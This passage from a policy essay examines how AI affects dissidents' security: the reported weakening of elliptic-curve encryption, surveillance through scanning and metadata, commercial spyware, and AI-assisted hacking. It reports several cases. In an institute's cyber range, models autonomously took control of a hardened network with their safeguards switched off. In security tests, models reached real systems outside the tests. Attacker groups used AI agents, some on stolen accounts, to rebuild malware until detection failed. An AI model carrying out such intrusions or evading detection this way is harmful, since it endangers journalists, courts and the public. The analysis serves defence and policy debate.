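None of these statements names a weakened algorithm. The most careful public guess is in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) by Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who maintains widely used encryption software. He notes that the NSA told operators to look for any use of elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. This rules out the popular 256-bit curves P-256 and Curve25519. The agency accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. Because it also mentioned no progress in building quantum computers, Valsorda infers that the attack runs on ordinary machines and that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

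The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving a curve off the list doesn't mean it is insecure. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times for the view that RSA is not affected.

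If Valsorda is right, the weakness matters a great deal for messaging, because Signal and WhatsApp are among the many programs that have used Curve25519 by default, according to Wang. However, *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) found no public record, as of December 5, of anyone breaking encryption in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical and that only a few organizations may be able to afford it.

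An attack that costs millions of dollars per conversation would threaten an exiled opposition leader, but it would be too expensive to use on a hundred thousand marchers. Signal also keeps changing its keys as people reply to one another, so an attacker who wanted a long conversation would have to break many keys. Ordinary protesters would be in danger later, if someone made the attack much cheaper.

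### Recording now, decrypting later

A government can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once it has a better method or a quantum computer. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already recording traffic to decrypt later.

Text messages are easy to store. A year of messages from the 25 million people in the earlier example would take up about 82 terabytes, which could fit on a few large hard drives. Encryption adds a little to this, and photos and calls add much more. Collecting the messages is harder. The government needs access to the network, and the messages are usually encrypted twice, once individually and again in transit between each phone and the app's servers.

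The mathematician Michele Mosca has a rule for judging the risk. Let x be the number of years messages must stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to safer encryption, and z the years until someone can break the current kind. If x + y is greater than z, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret. Suppose an organizer's contacts would face arrest if the police identified them in the next ten years, the app will take two years to switch, and an attack is eight years away. Ten plus two is more than eight, so everything the group writes before the switch is at risk.

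The time that messages must stay secret, x, is unusually long for dissidents. A stolen credit card number is worthless once the bank cancels the card, but a list of people who hid a fugitive can endanger them for as long as the regime lasts. The danger can grow if a harsher government takes over and inherits the recordings. An organizer can't go back and strengthen the encryption on a conversation that has already been recorded.

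### What messaging apps already protect

Many phones already have post-quantum encryption. In September 2023, Signal began combining an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method for the first exchange of keys in a conversation. In October 2025, it announced that it would extend this to the new keys phones create as the conversation continues. Apple added similar protection to iMessage in 2024, and AppleInsider's *Where and how Apple has already implemented post quantum encryption* (2026) reports that Apple has been extending such encryption to its services for years.

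When the two methods are combined, an attacker has to break both to get the key. If Valsorda is right about the curves, the post-quantum part should still protect a recorded conversation. If someone later finds a practical attack on ML-KEM, the curve offers some protection, though perhaps less than people thought in the summer of 2026.

This protection has gaps. It covers only conversations that began using it, so the curve alone still protects Signal traffic from 2021 held in a police archive. Both phones also need a recent version of the app, which people may be unable to get if their handsets are old or their government blocks app stores. When Signal and Apple introduced their systems, they kept older mathematics for checking identities. Breaking that mathematics would not let someone decrypt old recordings, but it might let them impersonate a contact in a new conversation. Valsorda says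 the December news has made replacing those identity checks urgent too.

Most users can get the remedy for free. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, advise people to keep their software up to date, because better algorithms already exist and companies will deliver them in updates. A large app company can upgrade hundreds of millions of people within weeks, while an intelligence agency has to repeat the work for each conversation it attacks. Future messages are therefore much safer than old ones.

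### Who learns about the flaws first

Until recently, academic cryptographers published most of what the public knew about attacks on encryption, so secret police and the developers of dissidents' messaging apps could read about a new attack on the same day. A few AI companies now own the strongest tools for finding attacks, and the NSA wants to see what those tools find before anyone else does.

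*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) summarizes a December 6 Reuters report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI research on breaking encryption at the NSA's request. Anthropic reportedly stopped in October and the others in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied, and the joint statement of December 5 did not announce a pause. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff a breakthrough in this area could "melt the internet".

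Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require researchers to hold US security clearances for sensitive work, limit AI companies' customers in probing encryption for flaws, and give the agency a first look at important discoveries. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*).

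There is a good security case for some secrecy. If the companies published a working attack, criminals and foreign governments could use it against every system that had not yet upgraded. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, need until 2027 to finish upgrading. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work. A short delay gives app makers time to protect the people publication would hurt most, including dissidents whose own governments could not have found the flaw themselves.

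But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recalls that the NSA once placed a backdoor (a secret means of access) in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. This led cryptographers to suspect the elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000 using numbers supplied by the NSA. Research by Anthropic cleared the curves of that suspicion in October 2026. The public could believe the result because Anthropic published it, whereas an assurance from the NSA alone would have convinced few people.

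Wang suspects that the NSA had known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015, when it published a list of approved algorithms that left out P-256. This is speculation, and the British agency called the discovery new, which is slight evidence against it, though an intelligence service would have reason to conceal an earlier discovery. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that if the NSA did know, its silence deprived everyone of years of orderly preparation. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

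Secrecy would affect dissidents differently depending on where they live. An Iranian organizer may be safer if the US government keeps an attack on encryption secret from Iran's government. An American organizer gains much less, because the government most likely to investigate her has the attack. If AI companies could not tell app makers about a flaw, she would have no way to know she should change apps.

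*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, argues that the research should continue. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, but says nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. CIRG asks AI companies to also tell cryptographers which systems they tried and failed to break, since a failed attack by a powerful model is useful evidence that a system is sound.

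The events of 2026 support Goldwasser on this point. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that the next capable company could find them too. Wheatley cites estimates that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. If that is right, keeping the weaknesses secret for a few months can allow time for upgrades, but keeping them secret for several years would mainly leave the public unprepared. A short delay with a fixed end would preserve most of the benefit, but the proposals Reuters described do not appear to include one.

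### Laws that require access

A government that can't break encryption can order a company to weaken it. Whittaker traces this approach to the decades when the US government effectively monopolized encryption and discouraged academic research on it. In the 1990s the government still classified encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. It relaxed the controls in 1999, partly because online shopping couldn't work without secure payments. Current disputes are mostly about private messages and backups.

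Britain's dispute with Apple concerns backups. iMessage conversations are end-to-end encrypted, but a phone's ordinary iCloud backup can contain the key to them, and Apple can open that backup if a court orders it to. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection encrypts the backup so that only the user's devices can read it. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected this way, using the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which bars companies from revealing such orders. The Washington Post disclosed the order in February, and Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that month.

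The original order reportedly covered users worldwide. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop it, but the Financial Times reported in October that the British government had issued a new one limited to British users. Britain was able to weaken protection for millions of people without breaking the encryption itself, by putting legal pressure on a company with employees and customers in the country.

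Whittaker argues that nobody can put a backdoor into a network in one country without corrupting it everywhere, and gives the example of a British law endangering Belarus's government-in-exile. Apple's response shows that this is not always true, since it kept its backup protection for users in other countries. But those users can still be exposed through the people they write to. If a Belarusian exile in Vilnius protects her own backup and writes to a colleague in London who can't, the British government may be able to read both sides of their conversation from the colleague's copy.

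In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would have let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted apps, to scan for abusive images and for adults grooming children. The European Parliament adopted a position in November 2023 that exempted end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning. The Council, which represents the member governments, argued for three years before it agreed on its own version in November 2025. That version would make scanning voluntary, but would require companies to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services.

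The two institutions then had to negotiate a common text, and neither had asked for compulsory scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. Critics worry that a duty to reduce risk could push companies into "voluntary" scanning anyway. Under the Council's version, the Commission would also consider compulsory scanning again within three years. Signal has said it would leave a market rather than weaken its encryption. Leaving would protect the app's other users but give people in that market fewer safe choices.

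### How client-side scanning works

Client-side scanning checks messages on the user's own device before the app encrypts them. In the simplest version, the phone turns each photo into a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same if the photo is cropped or resized. The phone compares it with fingerprints of known illegal images and reports any match to the company or the police. The message is still encrypted when it is sent, as supporters can truthfully say, but the conversation is no longer private because someone else has already checked it.

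Apple announced a system of this kind in 2021 for photos on their way to iCloud. To limit mistakes, it planned to review an account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers objected that governments would demand additions to the list, and that users could not tell which images its fingerprints represented. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

AI makes scanning much broader. A list of fingerprints can find only copies of images that someone has already collected, while an AI classifier, which is software trained to sort items into categories, can flag a new photo or a sentence with a particular meaning. With a small language model on the phone, whoever controls the system could change the target by rewriting an instruction. They could switch from detecting an adult arranging to meet a child to detecting people arranging to meet in a public square, and users might see no difference in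 the app.

Scanning messages on the phone is also cheap for the government. To read everyone's messages on central computers, it would have to collect them and pay for the computing. When the scanning happens on the phone, the owner supplies the processor and the electricity. The government also doesn't have to decrypt the messages, since the phone reports only the ones the government is looking for.

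Scanning for rare messages still produces many false reports. If people in a country send a billion messages a day and a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, officers would receive 100,000 false reports daily. At ten minutes each, the ministry would need about 2,100 officers just to dismiss them. It could raise the classifier's cutoff or wait for several flags from the same person, as Apple planned to, but it would then miss people who discuss a protest only once.

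Committed organizers could often avoid the scanner by installing an unmodified app from outside the official store. Most people would not bother, so an organizer who wants a large crowd has to reach them on the apps they already have. Scanning may therefore do little against a small, disciplined cell but much more against a mass movement, which needs people who would join only after many others had.

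### What encryption does not hide

Encryption protects the content of messages much better than their metadata. To deliver a message, a service has to know where to send it, and a phone company can see when a phone connects to that service and roughly where the phone is. Signal is designed to keep very little metadata, less than other services keep. When US courts have ordered Signal to hand over data on an account, it has been able to provide little more than the dates the user signed up and last connected.

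A government that controls the phone network can learn about a group by tracking when phones receive data, even if the app keeps no records. Suppose a million phones in a city use the same encrypted app, and 1 percent of them receive data in any given second. When an organizer sends a message to a group, about 10,000 unrelated phones will receive data in the same second by chance. About 100 of those will also match the second message, and about one will match the third as well, so the phones that keep matching probably belong to the group. In general, if N phones use the app and a fraction p of them receive data each second, about N × p^k unrelated phones will match k messages by chance.

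In real traffic, some phones are off, networks delay messages, and many people are active at the same hours, so the police would need more than three messages, though they still would not need to decrypt any. An app could defend against this by delaying messages at random or sending meaningless traffic, but both use up battery and data, and people organizing in a hurry want their messages to arrive immediately.

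Using encryption can itself attract attention, as it does in Mali, where the state's surveillance platform flags people who use a VPN. In the earlier example of a city with one million residents and 1,000 protest organizers, suppose that 20,000 people use Signal, including 900 of the organizers. If the ministry watches only Signal users, it has 98 percent fewer people to watch, and the share of organizers among them rises from 0.1 to 4.5 percent. Encryption protects dissidents best when nearly everyone uses an app that encrypts messages by default, because the ministry then learns almost nothing from knowing that someone has the app.

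Whittaker makes a related criticism of the 1999 victory over export controls. The victory made strong encryption legal, but the US government also let companies collect whatever they liked about their users, so officials could often get what they wanted by asking the companies. She calls the result a trade of privacy for encryption. Stronger encryption won't change that, because a location record from an advertising company shows who went to a meeting even if no one else can read the invitation. It also doesn't protect a conversation from a group member who shows it to the police, or from spyware on someone's phone.

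## Does AI help those who hack phones, courts and election offices more than those who defend them?

Stronger encryption does not stop spyware, which copies messages on the phone itself, before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’* describes Graphite, spyware that the company Paragon sells to governments. Graphite can infect a phone without any action by its owner, then read encrypted messages and emails and access the camera, microphone and location.

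Courts and election offices have a similar weakness. Clerks must read sealed witness statements and voter rolls to do their jobs, so an intruder who takes over a clerk's account can read them too, and may be able to change them.

### The spyware market before AI

Spyware that infects a phone without the owner's help depends on zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. Phones keep apps apart from one another and from the core of the system, so one flaw is often not enough. An attacker may need one to get into a messaging app, another to get out of it, and a third to take control of the phone. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, found several attacks that chained three or more flaws (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

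Such chains are expensive. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2 million for one that could break into an iPhone without the owner tapping anything, and by 2024 a rival, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million. Governments that couldn't develop their own attacks rented them. In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus, charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten phones, a total of $115,000 per phone.

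Every use also risked the investment, because a researcher who found the spyware on one phone could tell the manufacturer, which would then fix the flaw on all its phones. So governments had good reason to choose targets carefully. In early 2025 WhatsApp, which has billions of users, warned 90 of them that someone had targeted them with Graphite. That December, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Sanctioned but Still Spying* (2025) announced warnings to several hundred accounts about another program, Predator. Neither count includes any attacks the companies missed.

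The spyware market was already widening access to hacking tools before AI had much effect on it. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and could link 42 of them to a particular kind of user. Spyware vendors or their customers accounted for 18 and state espionage groups for 15, the first time that vendors had the higher count. Privacy International's examples of spyware abuse come from Poland, Greece, Egypt, El Salvador, Mexico and the Gulf states, among others, and include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

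### The Zero Energy test

The best measurement of what AI adds to hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs are a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 only about 5 percent of the time.

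Each model began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrator control of the research division's computers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Both models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. In April 2026, AISI had reported the first model able to get through a small, weakly defended network.

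Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. An alert security team might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network lacked recent patches and one important Windows protection, and a setup error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

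Zero Energy resembles an office, so it is better evidence about a prosecutor's files than about a journalist's phone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to phones, because the company tested whether models could find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 percent and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". An up-to-date phone is one of the best-protected devices that most people own, so these results suggest AI will lower the cost of attacking phones more slowly than the cost of attacking offices. But Irregular's figures don't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

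OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its safety rules. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is mainly evidence of the second ability.

A ministry can't simply buy this capability, because the public versions of the models have safeguards, but it may not have to wait long for an open-weight equivalent. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models in AISI's hacking tests, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the more recent jumps.

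### Automated hacking in practice

When a security company learns to recognize a piece of malware, the hackers who use it normally have to pay someone to write a replacement. Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes a Russian-speaking group that automated this work. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its tools, rewrote and rebuilt any that were detected until they no longer were, and then prepared them for use. People still chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions. Anthropic says the evidence is consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

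The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole email from at least eight. It also went after at least two former senior Ukrainian officials by linking its own computers to their WhatsApp accounts as second devices. Once a computer was linked, WhatsApp's encryption gave no protection.

Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. This would hurt defenders who rely on recognizing known malware. It would matter less to those who look for suspicious behavior, such as an employee's account copying thousands of emails at night, because attackers still have to do the same things with a rebuilt tool. Anthropic gives no figures for how long it took to rebuild the tools or how often the new versions worked.

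Smaller groups could do similar things. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. Google counted 21 zero-days that attackers used in security and networking products in all of 2025. Comparing the two numbers overstates the group's results, since a possible flaw may turn out to be useless, but such a group would once have struggled to find any.

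Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tracked whether such capabilities are leading to more attacks. In late September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November 24, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited no new weaknesses. One of these tools was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission.

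### Journalists and activists

Most of the documented attacks on journalists' phones show how powerful spyware was without AI. Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage.it, had reported on links between Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party and neo-fascist groups. He was one of the 90 people whom WhatsApp warned about the spyware Graphite. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto unit that investigates spyware, at first couldn't confirm that the attack had succeeded. Its researchers explained in the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* that Android phones keep patchy logs, so a phone may have been infected even if they find no trace of spyware.

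Prosecutors confirmed the hack more than a year after the warning, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2026) add in *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm* that the targets included activists.

Even well-equipped investigators can disagree about whether a phone was targeted, so an ordinary activist has little hope of knowing whether hers is safe. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* gives forensic evidence that Graphite also targeted the iPhones of Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino and another European journalist, both of whom Apple had warned in April 2025. But the Italian prosecutors' experts found no trace of it on Pellegrino's phone, according to Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software.

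Police can also break into a phone in their possession. In February 2025 Amnesty International reported that the Serbian authorities had unlocked a student protester's Android phone with a product that exploited previously unknown security flaws. The product came from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells phone-extraction tools. Cellebrite then stopped some of its Serbian customers from using its products. None of these cases is known to have involved AI.

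AI played a part in an attack on a European media outlet in the spring of 2026. Anthropic found that a French-speaking hacktivist, working alone on stolen AI accounts, had used Claude to break into political parties, think tanks and media organizations. The hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. At the outlet, the hacker planted code on the website that collected technical details from thousands of readers' browsers, and used it to look for the editorial staff's logins. This was an attack by one citizen on others, so AI that makes hacking easier doesn't only help governments.

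AI's largest immediate benefit to spyware customers may come after they break into a phone. A journalist's phone can hold years of messages, many in languages or slang an analyst would need help with. The Russian group had AI extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a ministry does the same with data from phones, it will get more useful information from each infection, even if zero-days stay as expensive as they are now.

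### Courts and prosecutors

An intruder can harm a court by stealing its records, altering them, planting false evidence in a case or making people doubt its files. Theft is the best documented of these. In the summer of 2025, hackers broke into the electronic filing system of the US federal courts, which holds both sealed and public documents. Politico reported that the breach might have exposed the identities of confidential informants, and that the hackers had used weaknesses the courts had known about since 2020. The New York Times reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. Some courts went back to accepting their most sensitive filings on paper.

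The Russian group in Anthropic's report stole mail from a national prosecutor's office, the clearest case of AI-assisted theft from the justice system. Such mail can show whom prosecutors are investigating and which witnesses are talking to them, which a domestic ruler would also find useful. In 2021, researchers found Pegasus on the phone of Ewa Wrzosek, a Polish prosecutor who had opened an inquiry into whether holding a presidential election during the pandemic endangered the public.

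There is much less evidence that hackers altered court records. One of Politico's sources said they had tampered with about a dozen dockets in one US district, but another knew of no tampering. Damage from tampering is often easier to repair than damage from theft, because lawyers on both sides keep copies and a court can restore its backups, while a stolen informant's name can't be made secret again. But the hacktivist in Anthropic's report also corrupted one victim's backups, so that restoring them would bring the infection back. To protect against this, a court would need copies that can't be reached from its own network.

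Planted evidence can do severe damage even if it never leads to a conviction. Indian police arrested the activist Rona Wilson in 2018, partly because of incriminating letters on his laptop. Arsenal Consulting, an American forensic company working for the defense, concluded in 2021 that a hacker had controlled the laptop for 22 months and planted the letters. Indian investigators disputed this. Wilson got bail only in January 2025, after more than six years in jail without a verdict.

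That required no AI, but AI could make a forgery harder to spot. A language model with access to years of someone's messages could imitate their style and refer to real meetings and friends. Arsenal found its evidence in traces the hacker's software had left on the machine, not in the wording of the letters, so its method should still work against a perfect imitation. But the defendant must be able to get a copy of the disk and pay an expert, and the judge must be willing to consider the findings.

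Sometimes an attack mainly stops an office from working. In July 2025 the Dutch prosecution service disconnected itself from the internet for weeks after learning that hackers might have used a flaw in its remote-access software. Thousands of organizations used the same product, so the service had not chosen bad software. There is no public evidence that AI was involved.

### Election offices and voter records

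The same kinds of harm have different consequences in an election. In June 2025, hackers got into a website that Arizona's election officials run for candidates and replaced candidates' photos with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of Iran's Islamic Republic. The state's voter registration database was on a separate system and unaffected. The hackers changed only trivial records, and the main danger was that voters would wonder what else the hackers had changed. Officials have not attributed any part of the attack to AI.

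None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's report is an attack on an election office. The closest is the French-speaking hacktivist's theft of about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that runs political campaigns. The hacker put these records and other stolen data, including information from breaches of the justice system, on a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. A secret police force would learn more from a party's database than from a voter roll, which usually gives names and addresses but in most countries doesn't show whom people support.

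Deleting or changing entries on the voter roll could do more direct harm by creating long lines or causing officials to turn people away. An election office can limit the damage by keeping printed copies of the roll and letting people cast provisional ballots, which officials count after confirming that the voter is eligible.

Changing the result itself is hard when people vote on paper. Suppose a million people vote and candidate A wins by 52 percent to 48. To make the computers report a victory for B, a hacker has to change more than 20,000 votes, or 2 percent of them. Officials can then pick paper ballots at random and compare each with the computer's record of it. The chance that they miss every changed vote after checking n ballots is about

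0.98^n.

After 230 ballots, the chance of finding no mismatch is less than 1 percent. One mismatch would lead officials to check more ballots and, if necessary, count them all by hand, though it wouldn't prove fraud. A more skilled hacker can't change these odds, because paper ballots can't be altered through a network.

The protection works only if officials keep the ballots secure and carry out the check. It is weaker in a close race, since a hacker who has to change only 0.1 percent of the votes would escape a check of 230 ballots about four times in five. People who already believe that the officials are lying won't be persuaded by it either. And a hacker who only wants to spread doubt doesn't need to change any votes, but can break into an election office and publish screenshots.

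A government may not need to hack its own country's election offices to get their data. In September 2025 the US Justice Department began suing states that refused to give it their full voter lists, including drivers' license numbers or parts of Social Security numbers. Security software can't protect a database from a court order, so hacking is most useful to a government when courts or local officials would refuse to hand over the data.

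### What AI does for defenders

A manufacturer can fix a flaw once and send the correction to every supported phone. In February 2025, Apple fixed the flaw behind the Graphite attacks on the two journalists' iPhones. Paragon's customers could no longer use it against anyone who had installed the update, and Paragon had to find or buy another.

AI helps manufacturers look for flaws before attackers find them. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, whose software is at the core of every Android phone, had patched more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne credited AI with letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

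This could make spyware much less reliable. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, studied more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed only 5.7 percent of them in a given year. If r is the yearly chance that someone exposes any one flaw, a chain of k flaws survives the year intact with a probability of

(1 − r)^k,

assuming that the discoveries are independent. At Ablon and Bogart's rate, a chain of three flaws has an 84 percent chance of lasting a year. If AI raised the rate to 30 percent, the chance would fall to 34 percent. The spyware company would have to replace only the broken link, and could use AI to look for a new one, but it would have to do so far more often.

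Manufacturers have also made some classes of flaws harder to exploit. Charrier and colleagues found that about 35 percent of the zero-days used in 2025 involved mistakes in how software handles memory. That September, Apple introduced iPhones whose processors check for many of these mistakes as programs run. Owners of iPhones and recent Android phones can also switch on a stricter mode that disables features attackers often target. Browsers, once a favorite target, accounted for less than 10 percent of the year's zero-days. Charrier and colleagues think this shows that hardening works, but they suspect that attackers have also become better at hiding.

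Warnings from manufacturers and app makers make spying riskier for governments. Without WhatsApp's message, Cancellato probably would not have had his phone examined, and the prosecutors might have had nothing to confirm. Paragon later canceled its contracts with Italian government customers. A warning comes too late to protect messages the spyware has already copied, but it can alert sources and create a scandal that makes the next government hesitate to use spyware.

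### Late patches and old phones

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw in everyone else's phones. They compare the old software with the new to see what changed, then attack people who haven't updated. AI speeds up this work. If a fraction s of phones no longer get updates, and half of the remaining unpatched phones install the patch every h days, the share still exposed after t days is

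s + (1 − s) × 2^(−t/h).

Suppose that a fifth of phones are too old for updates and that h is ten days. The table shows how many phones are still vulnerable when attackers are ready.

| Time attackers need after the patch | Phones still exposed |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 30% |
| 7 days | 69% |
| 1 day | 95% |

Manufacturers can respond by installing updates automatically. If half of the phones still waiting for a patch installed it every three days, attackers who needed a week would find 36 percent of phones exposed instead of 69 percent. But faster updates can't bring the figure below 20 percent, because the old phones never get the patch.

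Richer citizens benefit more from AI's help to defenders because they can afford newer phones. A lawyer with a new iPhone benefits from nearly everything that defenders have gained from AI, but a village organizer's six-year-old Android phone may have flaws that the manufacturer will never fix and that a cheap AI model can exploit. Since June 2025 the European Union has required manufacturers to update new phone models for at least five years after sales end. The rule doesn't cover the secondhand phones already in use in poorer countries, where many of the people most at risk from their governments live.

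### Small public offices

Courts and election offices often have computers as old as the organizer's phone, and more of them to maintain. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that AI helps attackers more because they are freer to use it. Martin reports that Chismon started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A hacker can let an AI agent try things until something works, but a court that lets an agent shut down suspicious accounts risks locking out a judge in the middle of a trial.

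Money is another obstacle. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed to AI that can uncover old weaknesses. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An office can prevent that without advanced AI, but it needs staff with time to change the passwords.

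The United States has roughly 10,000 local election offices, many with only one or two staff. If an attempt on each cost $168, as in the median run against Zero Energy, trying all of them would cost about $1.7 million. Even if only 1 percent of the attempts succeeded, the attacker would get into 100 offices. The real cost could be quite different, since these networks vary and some have people watching them. An attacker who wanted to change an election's outcome would also need to get into offices where the race was close, and would then have to get past the paper ballots. But an attacker who only wanted to make voters distrust the count could use any of the 100.

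Small offices can protect themselves by sharing defenses. A state government can run security for all its counties, or a cloud company can patch thousands of customers at once, which gives a two-person office some of the advantages of a large phone manufacturer. Sharing defenses requires trust between the offices and whoever protects them. In early 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency stopped funding a center that had shared warnings among election offices. Arizona's top election official did not report that summer's attack to the agency, citing a loss of confidence in it.

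For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at public offices, where old weaknesses are common and slow to be fixed. On up-to-date phones, the benefit is more evenly split, and AI may even favor defenders if manufacturers find the flaws that spyware relies on faster than spyware companies can find new ones.

### Flaws that governments keep secret

That last possibility depends on people reporting the flaws they find, but governments often prefer to exploit them. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the NSA's attack code. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code, and in May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. The hospitals were vulnerable because they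 had not installed the patch in the two months since its release, and because the NSA had kept the flaw secret for years before that.

Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. This may speed up repairs, but it also gives Chinese intelligence agencies a chance to use a flaw before the public has a patch. The government can therefore benefit whenever a Chinese company uses AI to check its own software for flaws.

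AI makes it riskier for a government to keep software flaws secret. When outsiders exposed about 6 percent of zero-days a year, an agency could expect most of the flaws it knew about to stay secret for a long time. If students with a chatbot subscription can find a dozen possible flaws in a month, a foreign intelligence service is more likely to find one the agency is hiding and use it against courts and election offices in the agency's own country. An agency worried mainly about foreign attacks would then have more reason to report flaws to the manufacturer. One that wants to read its opponents' phones may accept the risk and keep the flaws secret.

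## Can citizens organize when the state can infiltrate groups and cut the network?

A protest needs far more people than its organizers know personally, so they have to appeal to strangers. Even if the organizers' phones are secure, censors can delete the appeal or informers can respond to it. If neither stops the protest, the government can cut the network.

### What censors delete

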